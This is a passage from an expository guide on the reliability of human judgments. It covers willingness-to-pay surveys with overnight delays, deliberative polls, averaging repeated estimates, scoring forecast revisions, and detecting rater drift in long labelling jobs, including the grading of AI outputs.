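|---|---|---|---|
| Made an inconsistent choice | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| Refused both vaccines on every card | 37 | 34 | 56 |

The difference between 22 and 14 is weak evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. About half of the people in each group answered in ways that made inconsistency impossible to detect, such as always choosing the typhoid vaccine. Among the rest, 22% of those who answered at once were inconsistent, compared with 13% of those who had a night to think first.

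The second row is harder to explain. Refusals among the people who revised their cards overnight fell from 37 to 34, but they should have risen towards 56 if a night's thought makes people refuse vaccines. These people may have felt committed to their first answers. If so, reviewing an answer overnight has a different effect from waiting overnight to give one. In Nigeria, by contrast, many people who had the chance to revise lowered their offers.

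The two groups in Hue may also have been different to begin with. The interviewers finished one group before starting the other, and 26% of the people who answered at once had been to university, compared with 11% of those who waited. Education can't explain much of the difference in price, though. For a cholera vaccine that was 70% effective for three years, people who answered at once would pay $5.92 and people who waited would pay $2.65. Even the university-educated people who waited would pay only $3.03.

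People given a night to decide could also talk it over, and across the four countries 69% consulted their spouse. These conversations don't seem to have caused the fall in what people would pay, because the fall was generally larger when Cook and colleagues left out those who had discussed the decision. This isn't conclusive, because people chose whether to discuss it. Overnight, respondents were also away from the interviewer, whom they may have wanted to please, and had time to remember what else they needed to buy. They reported thinking about the vaccines for an average of 37 minutes, but the time they reported had no clear relation to what they would pay.

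Nobody in these studies could buy the vaccine, so it is unknown whether the lower amounts were closer to what people would really pay. They may well have been, since surveys of this kind usually overstate real purchases. People who waited were also sometimes more certain of their answers. In Kolkata, India, 86% of them were very certain about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of those who answered at once, but there was no such difference for typhoid.

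Stable amounts don't show that people have thought enough. In several studies that Cook and colleagues review, people gave similar amounts when researchers repeated the survey weeks or months later. But a person who has to answer quickly both times could give about the same amount twice, and both amounts could be a third higher than the one they would give after a night's thought.

### What deliberative polls change

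Some researchers give people much longer than a night to think. In one British method, people met in groups to discuss the conservation of wild geese and ask questions, took a week to think, and then met again. People interviewed alone without time to think said they would pay two to four times as much as the groups. Over a third of the group members changed their answers during the week. Unlike most people given time but no discussion, the group members were less certain of their answers than people interviewed alone, perhaps because the discussion had shown them points of disagreement.

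Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, apply the same idea to public policy. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them balanced briefing papers. Participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts before answering the survey again. At the first British poll, held in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people discussed crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%, as Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell reported in *Considered Opinions* (2002).

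A fall like that could also come from the news or from answering the same questions twice. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an American poll with a control group. More than 500 voters met for a long weekend in 2019, while over 800 others only answered the questions. Among Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. The control group showed no comparable change.

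The control group makes it likely that the weekend changed people's opinions, but the weekend combined time, new information, other people's arguments and polite contact with opponents. To isolate the effect of time, organisers would need another group that spends as long on the questions without briefing papers, experts or discussion. Judging by the published comparisons, least is known about the effect of time alone.

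Two studies did separate some of the other parts. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues varied the order in which people at a poll in New Haven discussed two local issues, and surveyed them between the discussions. Discussion clearly moved opinions about sharing tax revenue between towns, an issue few people had thought about. It had less effect on opinions about expanding the airport, which was already a well-known controversy. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer followed a small Australian citizens' jury considering a road through a rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were reading, visiting the site and listening to witnesses than during the formal discussion afterwards. One small jury can't establish a general rule, but information and private thought may cause much of the change in opinion that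 people attribute to debate.

An organiser who wants raters to form considered views on an unfamiliar issue should not expect extra thinking time to have the effects of a deliberative poll, because raters can't learn facts they lack, such as how towns divide their taxes, by thinking longer.

### Can thinking spoil a preference?

In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler published *Thinking Too Much*, in which students tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked them. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic. The ratings of the students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated on average at 0.55 with a ranking by trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

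Wilson and Schooler's explanation fits Zaller and Feldman's scheme. Some considerations are easier to put into words than others. A student asked for reasons may mention that a jam is lumpy, because lumpiness is easy to describe, and then give it more weight than the pleasure of eating the jam. The student has thought about the jam more, but has drawn on a less representative sample of considerations. Zaller and Feldman cite related experiments in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes worse predictors of their behaviour, especially when they knew little about the subject.

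Biased recall is worse than random noise because extra thought can make a person more consistent while taking them further from their own balance of considerations. Suppose 60% of a person's considerations favour a jam, but writing reasons brings the unfavourable ones to mind more easily, so only 40% of those recalled are favourable. If the person recalls one consideration, they approve of the jam 40% of the time. If they recall five and go with the majority, they approve only 32% of the time, and the chance that they give the same answer twice rises from 52% to 57%.

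Both groups in the jam experiment had something to write, so it compares the effects of thinking about different things and doesn't show that extra time is harmful. The expert ranking is also a questionable standard for taste. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues used a better measure, the choosers' own satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. However, the posters and jams were both minor choices that people could make by looking or tasting, whereas someone choosing a pension has no comparable first impression for analysis to disrupt.

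In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people make better complicated decisions when they are distracted than when they think. Participants read about four imaginary cars, and the researchers counted the one with mostly good features as the best choice. Participants then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams. When each car had 12 features, about 60% of the distracted participants chose the best car, while those who had thought about it did no better than chance. The researchers suggested that people weigh complicated information unconsciously while their attention is elsewhere.

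Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 people, under conditions that earlier work suggested would produce a large effect, and found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis found that the advantages reported earlier came from small studies, in which chance produces large differences more easily. These results don't show that four minutes of thought helps, either. Participants could no longer see the list of features, so they may have spent the time rehearsing the few they remembered. The findings may therefore not apply to a rater who can look back at the material.

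The evidence against distraction therefore does not undermine the jam result. An organiser can avoid much of the risk by asking for reasons only after a judgment of taste, or not at all. A pilot could check whether the order matters by asking half the raters for reasons before they judge and the other half afterwards.

### Which answer should count?

Moral dilemmas illustrate the problem clearly because people's quick and slow answers can reflect different principles. In *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011), Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig gave people either a short or a long fixed time to decide whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save several. In dilemmas where this meant directly harming an innocent person, people with little time were more likely to say it was wrong. As in the dispute over whether haste makes people cooperative, it isn't clear whether having less time or having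 more time changed people's usual answer. Even if having more time did, a shift towards saving more lives is an improvement only for someone who already believes these cases should be judged by the number of lives saved.

The case for giving priority to the considered answer is that it usually takes more into account. The person in Hue who remembers the rent overnight already had it to pay during the interview, and would probably admit to overlooking it in the first answer. Sanitation bids in the Philippines stopped depending on the interviewer's opening price, which nobody would defend as a reason for valuing a toilet. In both cases, people can recognise the first answer as a mistake by their own standards, even though no outside standard exists. It also seems unfair to hold people to an answer they had no chance to think about.

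Zaller and Feldman's account supports the opposite case. If people have no single true attitude, reflection can't uncover one; it can only bring other considerations to mind, and which ones depends on how people reflect. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments in which asking people to concentrate on their feelings about something had different effects from asking them to analyse it. The same person could give three different considered answers after a night at home with their spouse, after a weekend with briefing papers, and on a form that asks for reasons. An organiser who calls one of these the real opinion has selected it by choosing the procedure.

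This disagreement is partly testable. If reflection corrects oversights, people who reflect in different ways should tend to reach similar answers, and should keep to them when they see their first answer again. If it only changes what comes to mind, their answers should vary with the method and return to where they were once the method's effect wears off. The willingness-to-pay experiments give some support to the first view, since amounts fell in most of the places where researchers tried a night's delay. The jam experiment supports the second. This difference makes sense, because people can check a price against their budget but judge a jam only by its taste.

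How long people should have to answer also depends on what the answer is for. Cook and colleagues note that many voters pay little attention to an issue until they enter the voting booth, so a survey that gives people a night to think may predict the vote less well than a quick one. A government deciding whether to subsidise a vaccine has more reason to want the answer families would give after looking at their budgets. Developers who use preference labels, which Ghafouri and colleagues warn may record no opinion at all, likewise have to decide whether the model's responses should appeal to people immediately or after some thought.

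When the two answers differ and the choice between them matters, the organiser can show the person both and ask which one they stand by, and why. The person has already made both judgments, so asking for reasons can't distort them as it did with the jams. The teacher who wanted more money for schools in May and less government in June would have to weigh the two against each other, perhaps for the first time. The answer might be a third position that didn't come up in either interview, such as cutting other services to pay for schools. If the teacher still can't choose, the accurate record is that they are torn, and more time won't change that.

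## Asking for a second estimate or a revised forecast

When a person gives two different estimates of the same quantity, their average is often closer to the truth than either one. Averaging helps less the more the two estimates share the same errors.

Suppose both estimates have the same bias, their random errors have a variance of σ², and those errors have a correlation of ρ. Then:

mean squared error of the average = bias² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

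If the random errors of two estimates each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the random error of the average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if ρ is 0 and leaves it unchanged if ρ is 1. The random error includes a person's own leaning as well as occasion noise, so two estimates by the same person tend to err in the same direction. Two people's errors can also be correlated, for example if both have read the same misleading article.

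The table uses a bias of 5 and a σ of 10.

| Estimates averaged | Correlation | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | | 125 | 11.2 |
| Two by the same person | 0.8 | 115 | 10.7 |
| Two by different people | 0.3 | 90 | 9.5 |
| Unlimited, by the same person | 0.8 | 105 | 10.2 |

Adding a second person's guess reduces the squared error by 28%, compared with 8% for a second guess from the same person. Even unlimited guesses from one person leave the random part of the error at ρσ², or 80 of the original 100, so they never reduce the error as much as one guess each from two people.

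Averaging two estimates can improve on the first even when the second is less accurate. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, worked out how much less accurate it can be. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, the average is closer to the true value than the first estimate whenever the second is between 70 and 110. A second estimate of 75 is off by 25, compared with 10 for the first, but their average is 92.5, which is off by only 7.5.

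### A second guess or a second person

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked the same questions again, either immediately or three weeks later. In both cases, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of averaging in another person's guess, and a delayed one gave about a third. If two people's errors correlate at 0.3, the errors in one person's two guesses would correlate at about 0.93 when the second guess is immediate and 0.77 when it is delayed.

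Steegen and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment, following a plan they had registered in advance. Later papers disagree about whether this replication confirmed the benefit of waiting.

Herzog and Hertwig tried to get the benefit of a delay without making people wait. They asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students then estimated each date again. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give a new estimate on that basis. The table shows the results of averaging each student's two estimates, and of averaging a student's first estimate with another student's.

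| Second estimate | Estimates on opposite sides of the true date | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 7.9% | 0.3 |
| Same person, assuming the first was wrong | 13.6% | 4.1 |
| Another person | 17.6% | 7.1 |

The gain from the special instruction was more than half the gain from another person, but it may partly result from how Herzog and Hertwig measured it. They took each student's median gain over the 40 dates. A student who repeats more than half of the first answers exactly has a median gain of zero, regardless of the other answers. Critics reported that the difference between the two instructions disappeared when they used measures without this problem. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cited several other studies in which people improved their accuracy by averaging their own estimates, but those studies support averaging in general,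 which the critics did not dispute.

A much larger sample comes from a Dutch casino chain, which asked visitors to guess how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass and offered a prize of €100,000 each year. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses from 2013 to 2015. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale because some guesses were many times too high. In 2013, the mean squared error was 3.12 for people's first guesses, 2.73 for their second and 2.47 for the average of the two. A typical first guess was therefore wrong by a factor of nearly 6, and a typical average by a factor of 4.8.

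Some of that improvement came from people getting better at the task, since their second guesses were more accurate than their first. Without this learning, averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.5 people. This is because people's consistent leanings contributed about twice as much variance as the random noise in each person's guesses. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, which is about a third of the total variance, while averaging across people reduces both.

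Waiting longer between guesses helped here too. Averaging a person's two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18% when they were made at the same moment and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. Over the same range, the correlation between the two guesses fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.5. People chose when to return, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't, and people could talk to others between guesses. Someone short of time can make more guesses instead, since five guesses within half a day were at least roughly as good as two guesses more than six days apart.

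An organiser who can get two estimates of a checkable quantity should usually get them from two people. Asking the same person twice makes sense when nobody else is qualified, or when the question is meant to measure that person's own leaning. For example, averaging one person's ratings of a poem gives a steadier record of their taste, which adding someone else's ratings would obscure. Averaging helps less with yes-or-no labels, because two conflicting labels make a tie and someone has to judge the item a third time.

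### Forecasts that ought to change

The number of objects in the glass stayed the same between guesses, but new information can make a forecast event more or less likely. Someone who estimates the chance of a ceasefire in March and gives the same estimate again in May is perfectly consistent, but may have missed relevant news. Unlike most opinions, forecasts can eventually be compared with a known outcome, so researchers can score both the first answer and the revision.

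The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a range of 0 to 2.

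If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, then:

expected Brier score = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*. People who want a good score therefore do best by stating what they believe.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how people revise forecasts. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Participants estimated the chances of political and economic events and could update their estimates whenever they liked. The main analysis covered 515 people who worked alone. The researchers used one set of questions to group them by how often they updated and how far they moved their estimates, then scored them on another set.

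| Usual pattern of updates | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

The cutoff for "frequent" was only 1.6 forecasts per question, including the first. "Small" meant an average change of less than 19 percentage points.

To find out why the small, frequent updaters did best, Atanasov and colleagues scored first and last forecasts separately. People who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often had first forecasts no better than others', but their last forecasts were much better. They also clicked on more links to news stories. Returning to a question probably didn't help by itself, because people who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others.

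Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters, on the whole, reacted slightly too little to new information, so telling them to make smaller updates would be a mistake. The researchers recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller updates made scores up to 4% worse, while updates 20 to 30% larger made them about 0.3% better.

The training experiment gives firmer evidence about cause because the organisers assigned the training at random. About an hour of instruction in probability, including how to use past frequencies and combine sources, improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 10% over a season. Trained people's updates were 12% smaller, though the course included no advice to make small updates.

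### Bias, information and noise

A better score could mean that a forecaster has become less biased, better informed or less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a model to separate these explanations and illustrates its parts with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters estimate the chance that both tosses come up heads, which is 25% before anyone sees a coin. The table adds each forecaster's expected Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale.

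| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |
| Sees nothing and thinks heads come up 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |

The forecasters who see a toss vary their answers by the same amount. Compared with seeing nothing, this variation lowers the expected score by a third if it follows the outcome and raises it by a third if it doesn't (lower is better). The amount of variation therefore can't show whether a forecaster is well informed or noisy, so the model compares many forecasts with many outcomes. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, information is variation that follows the outcome, and noise is the remaining variation.

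Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 30 days before each question closed. The organisers had randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams that could discuss their forecasts online. The next table shows how much each part of the model contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

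| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce biases such as ignoring how often similar events had happened before. Teamwork reduced both noise and bias, and it gave people more information. Team members had instructions to question each other and avoid groupthink, so a team that only exchanged estimates might not do as well.

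The result depends partly on how the model classifies errors. It counts forecasts that are too close to 0% or 100% as noise, though many psychologists would call that overconfidence a bias. If training made people more cautious about extreme forecasts, measured noise would fall. "Noise" also includes lasting differences between forecasters, so the figures don't show that individuals became more consistent from one occasion to the next. To measure that, the organisers would have had to ask people to forecast the same event twice with no news in between.

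Organisers can reduce noise by averaging different people's forecasts, without changing how anyone thinks. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, in which people trade on outcomes, also reduce bias and extract more information.

### Months of discussion, little movement

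Discussion helped the teams in the Good Judgment Project, but it doesn't always change people's forecasts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

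In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Rosenberg and Karger (2025) published the journal account as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

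People who already know the arguments should have taken them into account from the start, so they may barely change their forecasts after months of argument without being stubborn. But one group's forecast of 20% is more than 160 times the other's 0.12%, and both can't be right on the same evidence. At least one group therefore held a very inaccurate view throughout, and the stability of the forecasts doesn't show which.

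By September 2025, 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament's set of 172 had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the forecasts scored. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. On the 0 to 1 scale, those forecasts score about 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

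Despite the experts' advantage on AI, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-term risks, so these scores can't settle the larger dispute about those risks. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, without anyone having to persuade anyone else.

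### Telling a good revision from noise

The most direct test of a revision is to score the first and revised forecasts separately on the same questions. If someone moves from 60% to 75% and the event happens, their Brier score improves from 0.16 to about 0.06. A bad revision can improve the score on one question by luck, but over many questions good revisions should lower the average score.

Later forecasts have an unfair advantage because less can still happen before the question closes. To measure what discussion or extra thought adds, an organiser therefore needs a randomly chosen group that revises on the same date without the added discussion or thought. The organiser can also score the average of each person's first and revised forecasts. A revision that makes full use of what the person knew the first time should beat that average. If the average scores better over many questions,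 the revisions probably contain noise or go too far, and the organiser can use the average instead.

Forecasts can also be tested before the outcomes are known. A forecaster who expects to say 40% next month, on average, should say 40% now. Revisions should therefore be unpredictable from anything the forecaster already knew, including earlier revisions. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, people are probably reacting too slowly. If revisions tend to reverse, noise is a likely cause. Suppose a forecaster's real beliefs change by independent amounts with a variance of 50 squared percentage points each month, and each stated forecast adds independent noise with a variance of 25. Successive revisions then have a correlation of −25/(50 + 2 × 25) = −0.25. If the beliefs never change and the revisions come only from noise, the correlation is −0.5.

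This test needs a range of questions, because a sensible forecast often moves steadily in one direction. Suppose a president has a 10% chance of losing office in each of the next three months. The forecast that the president will lose office within that period should start at 27%, then fall to 19% if the president is still in office after one month, and to 10% after two. In 73% of cases the president survives all three months and the forecast falls every month, but in the others it jumps to 100%. Averaged over all cases, the change is zero. An organiser who looked only at presidents who survived would wrongly conclude that forecasters had been too slow to lower their estimates.

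The total amount of movement gives a further check, which Atanasov and colleagues took from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. For a forecaster who uses information correctly, the squared changes in a forecast, including the last step to the outcome, should add up on average to:

first forecast × (1 − first forecast)

If a forecaster updates rationally, the squared changes in their forecast, including the final move to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 25%, this is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Suppose the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who goes from 25% to 45% and then 9% has a total of 0.04 + 0.13 + 0.01, or about 0.18. A forecaster who goes from 25% to 75%, 20%, 70% and then 10% has a total of about 1.17. If totals are this high on question after question, most of the movement is noise.

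In the tournament, people who made small updates exceeded the expected total movement by an average of only 0.006, while those who made large ones exceeded it by 0.074. Yet slightly larger updates would have improved most people's scores. A noisy first forecast can explain both results. Someone who carelessly starts at 80% when the evidence supports 50% has to make a large correction, which adds to their total movement. If they stop at 60%, they have moved more than expected in total but are still 10 points too high.

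These checks on how forecasts change can't replace scoring the forecasts against outcomes. A forecaster who gives the past frequency of an event and never revises it can pass them while ignoring all the news.

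## Detecting drift over a long labelling job

When a rater labels the same items twice, random inconsistency changes labels in both directions, while drift changes more of them in one direction. In the earlier invented example of 200 comments, the rater moved 32 comments out of "offensive" and 20 in. If each of those 52 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight, so the 32 to 20 split is only weak evidence of drift. A split of 40 to 12 would be strong evidence, even though self-agreement would still be 74%.

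Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguishes between gradual departures from the agreed criteria within one scoring session and differences between sessions. A long job can have both, and they can have several causes.

| Source | What happens | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Raters learn the categories and work faster | Labels change early in the job, then settle |
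| Fatigue | Raters read less carefully | Errors increase during a session and fall after a break |
| Changed standards | Raters become stricter or more lenient | Labels for the same items move in one direction |
| Contrast | An item looks worse after several good ones | Labels depend on the items just before, whatever the date |
| Revised guidelines | The organiser changes a rule | Labels jump on that date, mostly in one category |
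| Supervision | Raters adopt the supervisor's standard | Labels move towards the supervisor's after feedback |

Organisers can't assume that raters will drift in a particular direction. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) describes three earlier studies of clinical exams, in which examiners score one candidate after another. Examiners seemed to become more lenient in one study and harsher in another, and the third found no general trend. None of the three could rule out a change in the candidates.

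Yeates and colleagues could detect drift because the examiners they studied scored the same videos of students at different points in an exam. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 points when they came early and 18.6 when they came late, so the examiners had become harsher. The exam scores as a whole, most of them for live students, showed no such trend. The quality of the preceding performances made no difference to the videos' scores, although earlier experiments had found sizeable contrast effects.

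### The same dialogues after 175 others

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The raters looked for 20 techniques, such as flattery. Ten raters were experts in psychology or communication, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

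Self-agreement was low, with a mean alpha of 0.442 (0.514 for the experts and 0.394 for the others). On average, raters kept about 65% of their labels for a technique, but this varied from 75% for the most stable techniques to 41% for "liking".

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Technique labels in total | 1,821 | 1,816 |
| Agreement between raters, experts (alpha) | 0.383 | 0.405 |
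| Agreement between raters, others (alpha) | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Average time per dialogue | 6.56 min | 5.86 min |
| Average certainty, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Reported workload | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The total number of labels hardly changed, but "labeling" gained 46% and "liking" lost 25%. Judging by a rough calculation, chance probably doesn't explain these changes. An average technique had about 91 labels in the first round. If raters dropped 35% of them at random and added about as many elsewhere, that technique's total would typically change by about 8 labels, or 9%. Rarer techniques would vary more, and a few raters could account for much of a change, but 46% is about five times that typical change. The raters were probably drifting as well as inconsistent.

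Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the drift as growing competence. As part of their evidence, they gave an AI model labelled dialogues as examples and tested how closely its labels for the main set of dialogues matched the raters'. The score was the number of techniques both named divided by the number either named. With 30 examples, the model scored 0.521 using first-round labels and 0.536 using second-round labels. With only three examples the difference was negligible, and fine-tuning a smaller model on the later labels raised its score by just 0.007.

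These gains are small, and they don't show that the later labels were more accurate. There were no gold answers, so the test compared the models with the same raters' labels from the middle of the job. After the first round, the organisers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. The middle and final labels both came after that session, so they would resemble each other even if the session had only taught everyone a new convention.

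The experts also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, 3.27 per dialogue compared with 2.28. That could be learning, or consequences could be easier to think of on a second reading. Familiarity may explain some of the increase in speed too, but raters also got faster over the 175 new dialogues, which suggests that practice helped.

### Crowdworkers, supervised teams and exam markers

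Simple factual tasks seem to produce much less drift. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed millions of image descriptions, questions and answers about images, and checks of those answers. They followed crowdworkers who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind. Accuracy fell for descriptions (from 97.9% to 96.6%) and questions (from 88.4% to 87.5%), but rose for checks (from 88.1% to 89.0%). The average time per check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

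Hata and colleagues counted work as accurate if it matched a majority vote of other raters, so they could have missed a drift shared by all the raters. But they also sent 15,000 items to new raters six months later, and the new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time. The raters' standard was stable, at least for questions such as whether "the zebras have stripes" describes part of a picture.

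Raters can stay accurate while their work changes in other ways. On that task, raters' descriptions became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of the long-term raters wrote unusually repetitive ones, often using stock sentences that would suit almost any image. Such sentences could be true but of little use for training a model.

In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues required some raters to get 96% of hidden test questions right and others only 70%. The stricter requirement didn't significantly change accuracy, but it made people leave. Of the 267 raters who could see their score and faced the 96% requirement, 200 stopped after falling below it. A stable average can therefore result partly from weaker raters leaving. Among people who stayed for at least 200 question-writing tasks, accuracy on the first five predicted accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average,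 while assuming that everyone would perform at the group average gave an error of 6.9 points.

Supervision can make labels drift towards the supervisor's. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) studied teams that looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes. Every week an expert relabelled 100 memes and discussed the errors with the raters. The main team made significantly fewer errors over the rest of the job than in the first week, when it had not yet received feedback. Wrong labels spiked in weeks 3 and 7 and then fell, while missed techniques remained common throughout.

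Bassi and colleagues treat the falls after the spikes as a sign that the feedback worked. But an unusually bad week tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, especially if it happened to contain harder memes, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. The expert who taught the raters also judged their answers, so the raters may partly have learned that expert's preferences. Agreement between raters was a poor guide to whether they matched the expert.

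Individual exam markers can vary in accuracy while the group's average stays steady. Leckie and Baird found in 2011 that novice and experienced markers of an English essay changed in similar ways over time, but individual markers' accuracy varied significantly. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), which summarises their study, reports a similar pattern among 1,329 raters who scored short written answers in American school tests. About 5% of the answers they saw were hidden test items that experts had already scored. Individual raters' accuracy changed meaningfully from day to day, although the group's average did not.

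That study measured the size of each error and ignored its direction. A rater who went from half a point too generous to half a point too strict would appear unchanged, even though students would get lower scores. Supervisors also monitored and corrected the raters, so the results don't show what would happen without supervision. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covered a longer period, from 2002 to 2014, and found that individual markers' severity and consistency were unstable, which made them hard to predict from one exam to the next.

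### Criteria drift

People who grade AI outputs may change their standards because of the outputs they see. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched as nine professionals who build AI products graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. The professionals needed criteria to grade the outputs, but discovered some of those criteria only by grading.

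Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by rejecting any output with even one item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades. But one twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades. This raises self-agreement but records a judgment the rater no longer holds.

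If grading changes the criteria, an organiser can't write complete guidelines before anyone has seen the outputs. Replacing the model halfway through a job can also make the criteria change again, because the new model may fail in new ways. Shankar and colleagues didn't measure how many labels changed because of criteria drift, and a study of nine people working on one small task can't show how common it is.

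Later work has mostly designed tools around the idea. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a tool that derives scoring rules by comparing outputs that got the same score with outputs that got different ones. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for criteria where solutions to a task diverge. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) adds some evidence about human graders, who drifted over three rounds of judging AI answers. They also merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions and rewarded answers for having many references, relevant or not. Seeing more outputs can therefore make a rater's standard worse as well as better.

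One participant in the 2024 study suggested that everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. An organiser could start with a varied practice batch, discard its labels, write the guidelines and then revise them only on set dates. This won't prevent all criteria drift, but much of it should then happen before the labels count.

### Anchor items and control charts

To detect drift, an organiser needs items that stay the same while the raters may change. Anchor items are items with an agreed reference label, mixed into the ordinary work so that raters can't recognise them. The procedure is:

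1. Before the job starts, choose anchors that cover every category and a range of difficulty, and have experts agree on their labels.
2. Spread the anchors randomly through each session. If they all come first thing in the morning, they won't detect tiredness.
3. Give each rater some of their own earlier items again, to measure self-agreement.
4. Each week, plot each rater's bias on the anchors and self-agreement on the repeats.
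5. Late in the job, mix a random sample of the earliest items into the new work and have the same raters label them again.

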